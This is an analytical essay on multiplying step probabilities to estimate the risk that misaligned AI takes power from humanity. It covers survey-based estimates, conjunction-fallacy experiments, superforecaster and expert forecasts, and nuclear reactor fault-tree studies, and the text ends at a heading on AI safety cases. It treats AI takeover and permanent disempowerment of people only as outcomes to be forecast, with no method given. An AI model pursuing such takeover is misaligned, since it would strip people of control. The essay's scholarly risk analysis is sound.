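Adelstein's estimate of 2.6% also comes from a list of safeguards. If each of the five guaranteed survival, 2.6% would be an upper bound on the risk he was estimating, and a bound that low would support the optimist's case.

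But disaster can still happen after some of the items have worked. Harms noted, for example, that a shutdown saves humanity only if the ban that follows it lasts. By Adelstein's numbers, a shutdown prevents disaster in about 4.9% of futures. If the ban later collapsed in half of those futures and disaster followed, that would add 2.4 percentage points to his estimate of the risk, nearly doubling it.

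The total risk is the product plus an amount for each safeguard, which is the share of futures the safeguard seems to save multiplied by the chance that disaster happens in them anyway. A small chance of this adds the most risk when the safeguard seems to save the most futures, as alignment by default does in Adelstein's estimate. If disaster can still happen in those futures, the risk could be higher than his 2.6%. It could also be lower, since he may have missed ways to survive.

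Cappelen and his co-authors mostly avoid this problem by building success into their definitions. For example, a ban on the research counts as a cultural plateau only if it lasts long enough to protect humanity for thousands of years. This keeps the upper bound valid, but such a ban is far less likely than one of any length. A reader who gives "humanity bans the research" the probability of an ordinary treaty therefore overestimates the chance of lasting protection and brings the problem back.

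### Bates's estimate of 1.6%

Even with a complete list, people disagree widely about the probability of each step. In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Alex Bates, whose background is in health economics, argues that accounting for this disagreement makes the risk look much lower. Bates's best estimate is a 1.6% chance that out-of-control AGI causes a catastrophe if somebody invents AGI, and Bates considers it more likely than not that the actual risk is below 3%. The essay won a $25,000 third prize in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, though Schukraft notes in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges do not endorse everything in the winning entries.

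Bates adapted Carlsmith's model and asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each step. Fourteen described themselves as at least marginally expert.

| Step, given the ones before it | All 42 | The 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
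| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a task that would be catastrophic for humanity | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI encounters inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly everyone permanently | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the steps | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Answer to a single question about the whole outcome | 23.2% | 39.1% |

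Bates then created 5,000 artificial forecasts. Each one multiplies six probabilities, one for each step, and each probability comes from a respondent picked at random for that step. Just over half of the products were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used the same technique in 2018 to study why people see no signs of alien civilisations.

To get a single figure from the 5,000 products, Bates used the geometric mean of the odds. This means turning each probability into odds (20% becomes 1 to 4, or 0.25), multiplying the odds together, taking the 5,000th root and turning the result back into a probability. The answer was about 1.6%, while the ordinary mean of the same 5,000 products was 9.65%.

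### What uncertainty does to a product

Bates's explanation is that high and low answers don't cancel out. One answer of 10% cuts the product to a tenth of what it was, and even an answer of 100% at the next step can't raise it again. That is true of each forecast alone, but it doesn't follow that uncertainty lowers the average.

Suppose a disaster requires two steps, and each is equally likely to have a true probability of 10% or 90%, so the average for each is 50%. If the two steps are independent, the four equally likely products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their median, or middle value, is only 9%. Their mean is higher because of the 81%, and comes to 25%, the same as 50% × 50%.

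For any number of steps, the mean of the product equals the product of the means if the uncertainties are independent, however wide they are. The median usually becomes a smaller fraction of the mean as steps are added. With four steps like these, the mean is 6.25% and the median is 0.8%.

If the uncertainties are linked, the mean changes. For two steps X and Y, the rule is

mean of X × Y = (mean of X) × (mean of Y) + covariance of X and Y.

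The covariance is positive when the two probabilities tend to be high together. If both steps are 90% or both are 10%, with equal chance, the product is either 81% or 1%. Its mean is 41%, not the 25% you get by multiplying the two means. The gap grows with the number of steps, as it did for the good and bad worlds earlier. If instead one step is 90% whenever the other is 10%, the product is always 9%.

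Bates's data fit the rule for independent steps. Multiplying the ordinary average answers to the six questions gives 9.74%, almost the same as the mean of the 5,000 artificial forecasts. The 18.7% in the table is higher because Bates averaged the answers to each question with the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extra weight to answers very close to 0% or 100%. So the drop from 18.7% to 1.6%, which the essay presents as the effect of allowing for uncertainty, depends on which average Bates uses at each stage of the calculation.

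Drawing each answer from a different person also forces the steps to be independent. One reader objected that people's answers probably reflect a general outlook, and gave the example of an optimist who says 10% for all six steps and a pessimist who says 99% for all six. Multiplying each person's own answers gives one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. Mixing their answers at random lowers the mean to about 3%, mostly by creating imaginary forecasters who are optimistic about some steps and pessimistic about others.

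Bates had already listed sensitivity to correlation as a weakness of the method, and replied that the correlations in the survey were modest. Bates also worked out what happens if each respondent's six answers stay together:

| Way of summarising the forecasts | Each person's answers together | Answers mixed at random |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mean | about 17.3% | 9.65% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | about 2.3% | 1.6% |

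Some people skipped questions, so the two columns don't match perfectly, but mixing appears to cut the ordinary mean by almost half. Bates thought an error of about this size was tolerable when people are uncertain by a factor of ten or more. That is reasonable for a rough figure, but the choice between the two rows matters far more because it changes the answer by a factor of six or seven.

### Which figure a decision needs

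The work on alien civilisations is a poor model for this choice. Suppose a coin toss decided whether our galaxy has a thousand other civilisations or none. The average number would be 500, but there would be a 50% chance that we are alone, so the average is little help in judging whether we have neighbours. If a coin toss instead decided whether the risk of disaster is 0% or 100%, the average risk would be 50%, and that would also be the chance of disaster.

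Somebody who has to act now and can't learn more should therefore use the mean. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, a disaster would cost 100 units, and a precaution that costs 5 units would prevent it. The mean risk is 10%, so doing nothing costs 10 units on average and the precaution is worth buying. The geometric mean of the odds gives a risk of 4.6%, which would make the precaution seem not worth its price. Over many cases like this one, someone who skipped the precaution would lose about twice as much as someone who bought it every time.

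Bates's argument is stronger when people can learn more before deciding. If they could discover which risk they faced, they would buy the precaution only when the risk was 19%. Their average cost would fall from 5 units to 3, so the discovery would be worth up to 2 units. If they already knew that the risk was exactly 10%, there would be nothing to discover. The mean is the same in both cases, so only the spread shows whether research would be worthwhile. Bates therefore wants funders to spend much more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or low-risk world, and suggests starting with whether people could contain an AI that was trying to take over.

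The survey records a spread of opinions, which isn't the same as a spread of possible worlds. Another reader imagined two people who both answer 50%. The first thinks survival is pure luck, so no research could move the estimate. The second thinks alignment is either very easy or very hard, and that research could reveal which. The survey records the same answer for both, although research is worth far more if the second is right. The lowest of the 5,000 products also come from combinations of answers that perhaps nobody would endorse as a whole.

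Geometric averaging is a defensible way to combine different people's forecasts of the same event, and its supporters cite large tests in which it beat the ordinary average. Those tests would favour the 2.3% figure over the 17.3% one, but they don't justify mixing different people's answers first. The method is also very sensitive to extreme answers. A single 0% would bring the whole result to zero, so Bates changed every 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99%. Dropping the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, as a reader suggested, raised the estimate from 1.6% to about 7%. An estimate that changes this much when a few of the 42 volunteers' answers to each question are removed is weak evidence about AI.

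Bates's figure also covers only one kind of disaster. According to the average answers, about 27% of futures leave the chain at the third step because somebody deliberately gives AGI a task that would be catastrophic for humanity. Bates's model excludes these futures from the risk because such an AI isn't out of control. If a tenth of them ended in existential catastrophe, they would add 2.7 percentage points to the risk, more than the entire 1.6% estimate. Unlisted dangers like this would also raise the lowest products most. If every world had at least a 2% chance of disaster by some other route, the ordinary mean would rise by just under 2 points, but none of the hundreds of artificial forecasts that had shown almost no risk would still do so.

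## Do people judge chains of events too low or too high?

Critics of step-by-step estimates say they come out too low. The best-known experiments on how people judge the chance of several events happening together found that people's estimates were too high.

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman told 142 students about Linda, a bright and outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked the students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most of the students (85%) chose the second option. It can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

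They tried hard to eliminate the error. When they offered an imaginary $10 bet on one of the two statements, 56% of people still picked the worse bet. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake on a rating scale. Practising doctors did no better in their own field. One question described a woman with a blood clot in her lungs, which typically causes shortness of breath and very rarely causes partial paralysis. Across five such cases, an average of 91% of the doctors ranked the combination of an unusual symptom and a typical one as more probable than the unusual symptom alone.

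The forecasting experiments are closer to the debate about AI. In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked some students how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people in 1983. They asked others about an earthquake in California that caused such a flood. The average estimate was 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood. That July they put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group's average estimate was 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group's was 0.47% for the same break together with a Russian invasion of Poland.

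A story of AI takeover with plausible motives and causes could seem more credible in the same way, even though adding details can never make the whole story more likely. Multiplying protects against this error because a product of probabilities is never higher than its smallest factor.

But the flood experiment has another possible explanation. The two groups' answers can't both be right, and the experiment doesn't show which group was further off. The people asked only about a flood may not have thought of earthquakes, and so guessed too low. Tversky and Kahneman describe the earthquake as a reminder of how a flood could happen. Similarly, someone asked whether AI will cause a catastrophe might say 1% because they can't think of how it would happen. A detailed story could correct that mistake, though the story can't be more likely than the catastrophe.

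Costello and Watts (2017), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, note that people commit the fallacy at rates of 80% or more for some events and very rarely for others. People commit it much less often when they think about numbers of cases instead of probabilities, but that remedy is not available for AI takeover, which has no cases to count.

### Bets on marbles

Bets with known odds can show how far people's answers are from the truth, whereas Linda's story shows only that the answers can contradict each other. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of events. People overestimated the chance that every event in a series would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

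Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, describe three bets of this kind:

| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Draw red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red, replacing the marble each time | 48% |
| Draw red once from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
| Draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red, replacing the marble each time | 52% |

Most people preferred the first bet to the second, and the second to the third, so they chose the less likely event both times. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to people starting from the chance of a single draw, 90% or 10%, and not moving far enough from it.

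Beyth-Marom, in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, also concluded that people judge chains of events with different strategies in different situations, all of which lead to overestimates. One possible strategy is to average the probabilities of the steps. Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very commonly rate "A or B" as less likely than one of its parts, which is what averaging would produce. Someone who averaged Carlsmith's six probabilities instead of multiplying them would get 64%, not 5%. Nobody in the debate simply averages the steps, but even a slight tendency to do so would make a six-step story seem far too likely.

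This bias doesn't favour either side of the AI debate. People will probably overrate whichever outcome requires a chain of events, which is disaster in Carlsmith's model and survival in Soares's view. Tversky and Kahneman expected people to be too confident that a plan with many steps will succeed, and not worried enough that a complex system such as a nuclear reactor will fail. Multiplying the probabilities corrects both mistakes, so the marble experiments are a reason to multiply, but not to expect a low estimate of the risk.

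The second half of Bar-Hillel's result is also less general than it seemed. Yousif and Keil (2020), in *Illusory causal connections and their effect on subjective probability*, repeated it with a jar holding one red marble and 19 blue ones. The chance of drawing the red marble at least once in 20 tries, with replacement, is 64%, but people's average estimate was 42%. They then described pressing a button 100 times, with a 1 in 100 chance of a prize on each press. The chance of at least one prize is 63%. When people had to divide 100% among no prize, one prize and several, their answers implied a 75% chance of at least one. With marbles, the same format gave 38%. Yousif and Keil suspect that people imagine the button as drawing on a limited supply of failures, so each failure makes a prize seem more likely. Nobody has shown whether people think of repeated risks from AI more like marbles or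 button presses.

In all these bets, the experimenters supplied the probability of each draw and the draws were independent, so multiplying was certain to give the right answer. AI forecasters have to guess each probability and adjust it for the earlier steps. Critics of step-by-step estimates think people go wrong when they do this, and the marble experiments don't test whether they do.

Success at estimating quantities in parts doesn't settle the matter either. To work out how many piano tuners a city has, someone can estimate the number of households, the share with a piano and how often each piano needs tuning. This helps if the person knows more about the parts than about the total, and an overestimate of one part can cancel an underestimate of another. Probabilities can't go above 100%, which limits the cancelling. If every step in a chain has a true probability of 98%, a forecaster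 can be at most 2 points too high on any step but can easily be 20 points too low. Overestimates and underestimates can cancel much more easily when the true probabilities are near 50%.

### What people miss in a list

People also have to judge whether a list is complete, and they seem to be bad at it. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied diagrams that sort the ways a system could fail into branches. People were "quite insensitive" to what the researchers had left out. When the researchers split one branch into two, people judged that kind of problem more important. Adding detail to the whole diagram made little difference.

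In 1994, Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed support theory, which describes this as part of a general pattern in which unpacking an event into its parts raises its judged probability. A person may assign a higher probability to "death from heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" than to "death from natural causes", though the two descriptions mean the same thing.

These results support Dung's view that people who work from a list overlook the disasters, or the ways to survive, that are missing from it. The effect of splitting an entry depends on the entry, since Adelstein's two entries for alignment could make safety look more likely, and separate entries for viruses, drones and hacking could do the same for disaster. Splitting a path to disaster into steps that must all happen is different, because each step adds another factor to the product.

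### Superforecasters and Carlsmith's premises

In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events over short periods, to review Carlsmith's report and put numbers on his premises. They first answered alone. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they could challenge each other, and reopened them in May for a last round. The results appear in Carlsmith (2023), *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

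| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 58% |
| Some cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| They disempower nearly everyone | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |

The superforecasters' first three probabilities multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%, but their last three multiply to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his 25%. They mostly doubted that misaligned systems would do enormous damage, and doubted even more that the damage would lead to a permanent loss of human control.

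Part of the gap is about ethics rather than forecasting. Carlsmith regards the last premise, that it would be a catastrophe if AI systems permanently took power from nearly everyone, as largely an ethical question. If the superforecasters had accepted his 95% for that premise, the product of their probabilities would be more than twice as high.

Some of their other answers are hard to reconcile. They gave an 80% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 but only a 40% chance of AGI by then. The definitions differ, but Carlsmith wonders whether they differ enough to explain the gap. They also gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200 if AGI arrives by 2070. Combined with their 40% for AGI, that implies a risk of at least 2.4% by 2200. They gave a 1% chance that all six premises would hold by 2070, though the longer period could explain the difference.

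Carlsmith lowered his confidence somewhat but did not move far towards the superforecasters' figures. He had already assumed that many thoughtful people would put the risk lower than he does, the written reviews hadn't persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions about the distant future.

### How good is the forecasters' record?

A larger exercise the year before, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, also found superforecasters less worried than experts. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters.

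The institute had hoped the two groups would persuade each other, but they mostly didn't. One participant, commenting on Carlsmith's post about the superforecasters, said that his subgroup barely argued and that most of the superforecasters had not engaged with the arguments in any depth. The experts may also not have been typical. Of those selected, 42% had been to a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

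In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 AI sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI. According to its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the groups differed by about 20 percentage points on the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and neither group moved much towards the other. They were closer when asked about the next thousand years and a broader set of harms: extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. So part of the dispute was about how soon the harm would come and how severe it would be.

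Some of the tournament's shorter-range predictions can now be scored, and the forecasters did poorly on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
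| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The four results provide little more evidence than one would that the experts are also more likely to be right about extinction. All four depend on how quickly AI improved over the same few years, so anyone who underestimated that would probably get all four wrong. If the results were independent, they would favour the experts by about 65 to 1, but treating them as independent repeats the mistake with the jar of jelly beans.

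The experts also expected rapid progress in other technologies, and there they were too optimistic. They predicted that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in neither group did better than a simple rule that nothing would change. The institute also compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk and found that the correlations were all close to zero.

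Even a perfect record of forecasting AI progress would be little evidence of accuracy on most steps in the chain. If the superforecasters had put the probability of APS systems by 2070 at 100% instead of 80%, and changed nothing else, their product would have risen by only a quarter. Their low estimate comes from what they expect to happen after people build such systems, which benchmark scores don't measure.

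Waiting to see what happens doesn't help much either. If one person gives a disaster a 1% chance in some period and another gives it 10%, a period without the disaster is only 1.1 times as likely on the first estimate as on the second. Forecasts of extinction are even harder to test, because nobody would be left to score them if it happened.

However, faster progress might also make the later steps more likely by giving people less time to prepare. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel seem to think so. In May and June 2026, the institute asked them about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. According to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and a 10% chance if it is rapid. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best people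 at both mental and physical tasks. Someone who has underestimated progress therefore has a reason to reconsider a low estimate of the risk, though this doesn't show how far to raise it.

Without either assumption about progress, the experts gave 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports these figures along with forecasts by four leading AI models. The models' medians in September 2026 were 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, and their answers for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. An AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting test in July, but a good short-range record gives models no more authority on extinction than it gives people.

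None of the 2026 figures can be used as a P(doom), because a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity might leave the survivors in control, and an AI could take power permanently without killing nearly that many people. The median expert on the same panel gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause at least one much smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

### How large could the error be?

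Three sets of forecasts about AI allow a comparison between a long product and a more direct answer:

| Forecasters | Product of six steps | More direct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Soares | 69% | 77%, from three steps |
| Bates's 42 respondents | 18.7% | 23.2%, from one question |
| The 14 experts among them | 29.6% | 39.1%, from one question |
| Superforecasters | 0.2% | 1%, from their overall estimate |

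The product of the step probabilities is lower than the direct answer every time. The direct answer is between 1.1 and 1.3 times as high as the product for Soares and Bates's respondents, and five times as high for the superforecasters. The superforecasters' comparison is the least reliable, because their product of 0.2% comes from multiplying the group's median for each step.

The median direct estimate can differ from the product of the median answers even if everyone multiplies correctly. Suppose three people answer two questions. One says 10% and 90%, another says 90% and 10%, and the last says 20% to both. Their own products are 9%, 9% and 4%, so the median product is 9%. But the median answer to each question is 20%, and multiplying those medians gives 4%. With other answers, the gap could run the opposite way. The survey asked each superforecaster whether their own product differed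 from their direct estimate, and in which direction. Those replies would be better evidence than the medians, but Carlsmith's post gives no tally of them.

Both sides can explain why the products are lower than people's direct estimates. Yudkowsky would say that the product is too low because people hedge on each step and fail to update on the earlier ones. Someone who emphasizes the conjunction fallacy would say that the direct estimate is too high because a coherent story sounds more likely than it is. To find out who is right, researchers would need to have people forecast many real chains of events, both directly and step by step, and score the forecasts once the outcomes were known. Some chains would need nearly certain steps and others unlikely ones, because hedging lowers estimates for the first kind of step and raises them for the second.

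For now, the experiments give good reason to distrust gut estimates of how likely a long, detailed story is, because they will often be too high. The experiments don't show that people who guess each conditional probability and multiply also overestimate, and the comparisons for AI hint that such products may be somewhat too low. The likely size of that error matters as much as its direction. If Carlsmith's product were too low by the largest factor found among Bates's respondents, the corrected figure would be about 7%. Reaching Soares's 77% would still require a different view of alignment and of how people would respond to failures.

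## Have failure-chain calculations worked as safety evidence in engineering?

Nobody has yet checked a large set of long probability chains about AI against outcomes. But nuclear engineers have been trying to calculate the probability of chains of failures since the 1950s, and reactors have run long enough to test some of the results.

Nuclear engineers most want to prevent meltdowns. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so a reactor that loses its cooling can overheat until the fuel melts and releases radioactive material. Meltdowns are too rare for anyone to learn much from counting them, so engineers split them into steps.

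### Fault trees and event trees

An event tree starts with something going wrong and follows what could happen next. A fault tree starts with a failure and works backwards to its possible causes.

Suppose a reactor's main cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and the fuel melts if the emergency cooling then fails. Those two steps make a small event tree. To find the chance that the emergency cooling fails, engineers draw a fault tree. Say the system has one water tank and two pumps, and either pump is enough. The cooling fails if the tank is empty or if both pumps fail. Say also that the tank is empty once in 100,000 times, and that each pump fails once in 1,000 times, independently of the other. Both pumps then fail together once in a million times, and adding the two routes gives 11 failures in a million. Multiplying by the chance of a broken pipe gives one meltdown in about 90 million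 years.

This is a step-by-step estimate with a disjunctive part. It is attractive because engineers can estimate how often a whole system will fail, even if it never has, from records of how often pumps, pipes and valves fail.

The calculation depends heavily on the pumps being independent. A careless mechanic might service both, or a flood might reach both. Suppose a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that also disables the other pump. Both pumps then fail for a shared reason once in 10,000 times, and separate failures rarely coincide. The pair therefore fails about 100 times as often as it would if the pumps were independent, and the expected time between meltdowns drops from 90 million years to 9 million.

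Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The probability to use in the product rule is the second pump's chance of failing given that the first has failed, which is about 1 in 10, not 1 in 1,000. Adding a third pump of the same kind hardly helps. If the shared causes disable all three, the pumps still fail together about once in 10,000 times, compared with once in a billion if they were independent.

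### The Reactor Safety Study

Early attempts to calculate the risk of a reactor accident went badly. In 1953 a statistician at General Electric, which ran the government's plutonium reactors at Hanford, proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) reports that the company found within eight months that it couldn't get realistic numbers, partly because its statisticians didn't know reactors and its engineers didn't know statistics. Four years later, the Atomic Energy Commission asked experts how likely the worst kind of accident was. The commission settled on roughly one in a million per reactor per year but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*.

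In the mid-1960s a contractor tried again and put the chance of a major reactor accident at between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion per year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before having one. The commission didn't believe these estimates and came to see common-cause accidents as a large source of the error.

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering, to lead a much bigger study. Some officials hoped that fault trees would prove reactors safe, according to a later history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over as regulator in 1975. The study took three years, 60 people and about $4 million. The NRC published it in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually known as WASH-1400.

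Rasmussen's team put the chance of a meltdown at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or 1 in 200 per year for the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by 1980. They thought most meltdowns would kill nobody outside the plant. Their summary put the chance that 100 reactors would cause an accident killing at least 1,000 people at 1 in a million per year, about the same as the chance of a meteor killing that many. They estimated that their probabilities could be too high or too low by a factor of five.

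Robert Budnitz, a physicist who later helped review the study, says the method made accidents look more frequent than people had expected but usually less harmful.

### What the reviewers found

After a congressman complained that the summary gave a misleading impression of certainty, the NRC appointed seven experts to review the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1978), the reviewers, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, called the method sound but said they couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. They were sure that the margins of error were "greatly understated".

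The reviewers found mistakes in both directions. Rasmussen's team had not counted workers' ability to improvise during an accident, as workers did during the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant, and had often made cautious assumptions because regulators did. Both choices made the risk look higher. But the team had also handled common-cause failures badly, and the reviewers weren't convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the study claimed. The team had examined only two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others. Many of those lacked a device that cut the calculated risk from one type of accident by a factor of ten in one of the two reactors.

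The reviewers' harshest criticism was about control rods, which stop the chain reaction when they enter the core. Rasmussen's team estimated the chance that three neighbouring rods would all fail. The chance of one rod failing is about one in 10,000, so if the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a trillion. If the other two also failed in 1% of the cases where one did, the chance would be one in a million. The team used the geometric mean of these two extremes, which is one in a billion. The ordinary average is one in 2 million, which is 500 times higher.

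Alex Bates's estimate of AI risk depended on the same choice between two averages. In the reactor study, neither average had much support. Lewis and his fellow reviewers called the lower extreme absurd and wrote that "the degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind". They preferred to calculate from experience. During a test in Germany, operators had found a reactor's entire shutdown system out of order, the only such failure in 659 years of reactor operation. That implied about 6 failures for every 100,000 times the system was needed, four to five times the figure in WASH-1400.

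In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. Its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a policy statement saying that the commission no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable. The commission still wanted its staff to use the method more widely. They could use it to compare designs or rank possible accidents, but not to estimate a system's absolute probability of failure without adequate data.

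### Three Mile Island and the record since

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, part of the fuel melted in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A pump failed, and the backup pumps supplied no water because of an unauthorised maintenance procedure. A relief valve then stuck open and let cooling water escape, but the controls showed it as closed. The operators misread the situation and shut down the pumps that were still cooling the core. The public received no significant dose of radiation.

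The Three Mile Island accident was a small loss of coolant made worse by human error, and WASH-1400 had identified both as important sources of risk. The study had therefore pointed to the right kind of accident, whatever the faults in its estimate of total risk. Lewis and his colleagues had complained in 1978 that the NRC's research and regulation didn't yet reflect these findings. The accident also included a common-cause failure, since one maintenance problem disabled all the backup pumps.

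The accident made 1 in 20,000 look much too low, but stopping the count just after an accident would do that to almost any estimate. At that rate, the chance of a meltdown during the 659 reactor-years that the reviewers had counted was only about 3%. American power reactors have now run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years without a second meltdown at a plant of the kind Rasmussen's team studied. One meltdown in 5,000 reactor-years is four times the team's estimate and just inside their margin of error. If the estimate was right, the chance of at least one meltdown in that time was about 22%.

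This is weak support for the estimate, because one meltdown in 5,000 reactor-years is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 900 to 1 in 200,000 reactor-years (95% confidence interval).

The worldwide record is worse. Power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year would predict one meltdown. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima melted five reactor cores. If those meltdowns were independent, the chance of seeing at least five at that rate would be only 0.4%. But a single tsunami disabled the backup systems at Fukushima and led to three of them. Counting three accidents instead of five meltdowns raises the chance to 8%. Chernobyl also had a design that WASH-1400 didn't cover, so the worldwide record is a poor test of its estimate. Counting the Fukushima meltdowns separately does show that people can make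 the common-cause mistake when they check a prediction as well as when they make one.

Regulators can learn more from near misses, which let engineers check the early steps of a chain without waiting for the last one. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, the NRC screened 19,400 reports of problems at American plants from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 that could have been early steps towards severe damage. It judged 52 of them significant, and ranked Three Mile Island first and the Browns Ferry fire second.

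Later researchers repaired several of the study's weaknesses. Bartel describes how they developed methods for earthquakes, fires and human error, and began using computers to analyse failure data. A German study using similar methods got similar results. In 1988 the NRC adopted a rule on the complete loss of alternating-current power at a plant, a danger that Rasmussen's team had identified 13 years earlier. But an NRC working group later found that some plant models in use were out of date and that the data were often poor.

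Budnitz now says that the study missed no important accident sequences and that its frequencies were "more or less right". He knows the subject well, but he also ran the NRC's research office while it was building on the study. The record of meltdowns is too short to prove him right about the frequencies.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A chain can have good data for every step and still rest on a mistaken argument. Ord and colleagues' formula, given earlier, implies that the true risk is at least the chance that the argument is flawed multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it is, however small the calculated risk.

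Their main example is the particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Some people feared that its collisions could create a strange form of matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the stars. In 1999, one group used this evidence to calculate a risk below 2 in a billion per year.

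Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had just a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere was 0.3%. The calculated figure would then be a fair summary of the risk only if the chance of disaster, given an error, was below about one in 1.5 million, and nobody had given a reason to think it was that low.

In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be left to observe its destruction. They corrected for this and calculated a risk below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw didn't mean that the collider was dangerous. But experts had relied on a faulty argument for years without noticing.

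Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg distinguish errors in the underlying theory, in the model built from it and in the arithmetic. In 1954, American physicists expected a nuclear test to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT, but it released 15 million. Their general theory was adequate, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Arithmetic errors also occur in hospitals, where studies suggest that staff get the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the times they give a drug.

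Extremely small figures therefore deserve little trust. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist said in a talk that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider was below 1 in 10^40. No human argument is anywhere near that reliable. The collider's published safety case was better because it had three layers of argument. Any black holes the collider produced should evaporate at once. If they don't, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have shown whether such black holes are dangerous. If they neither evaporate nor keep their charge, any that could quickly consume the Earth would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

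Extra arguments reduce the chance of a fatal flaw, just as extra pumps reduce the chance of losing coolant. But arguments, like pumps, can fail together if they share a fault, as when they all rely on the same mistaken piece of physics.

This kind of doubt matters most for extreme estimates, so it is a particular problem for a developer who claims that a new AI system poses negligible risk.

### Safety cases for AI

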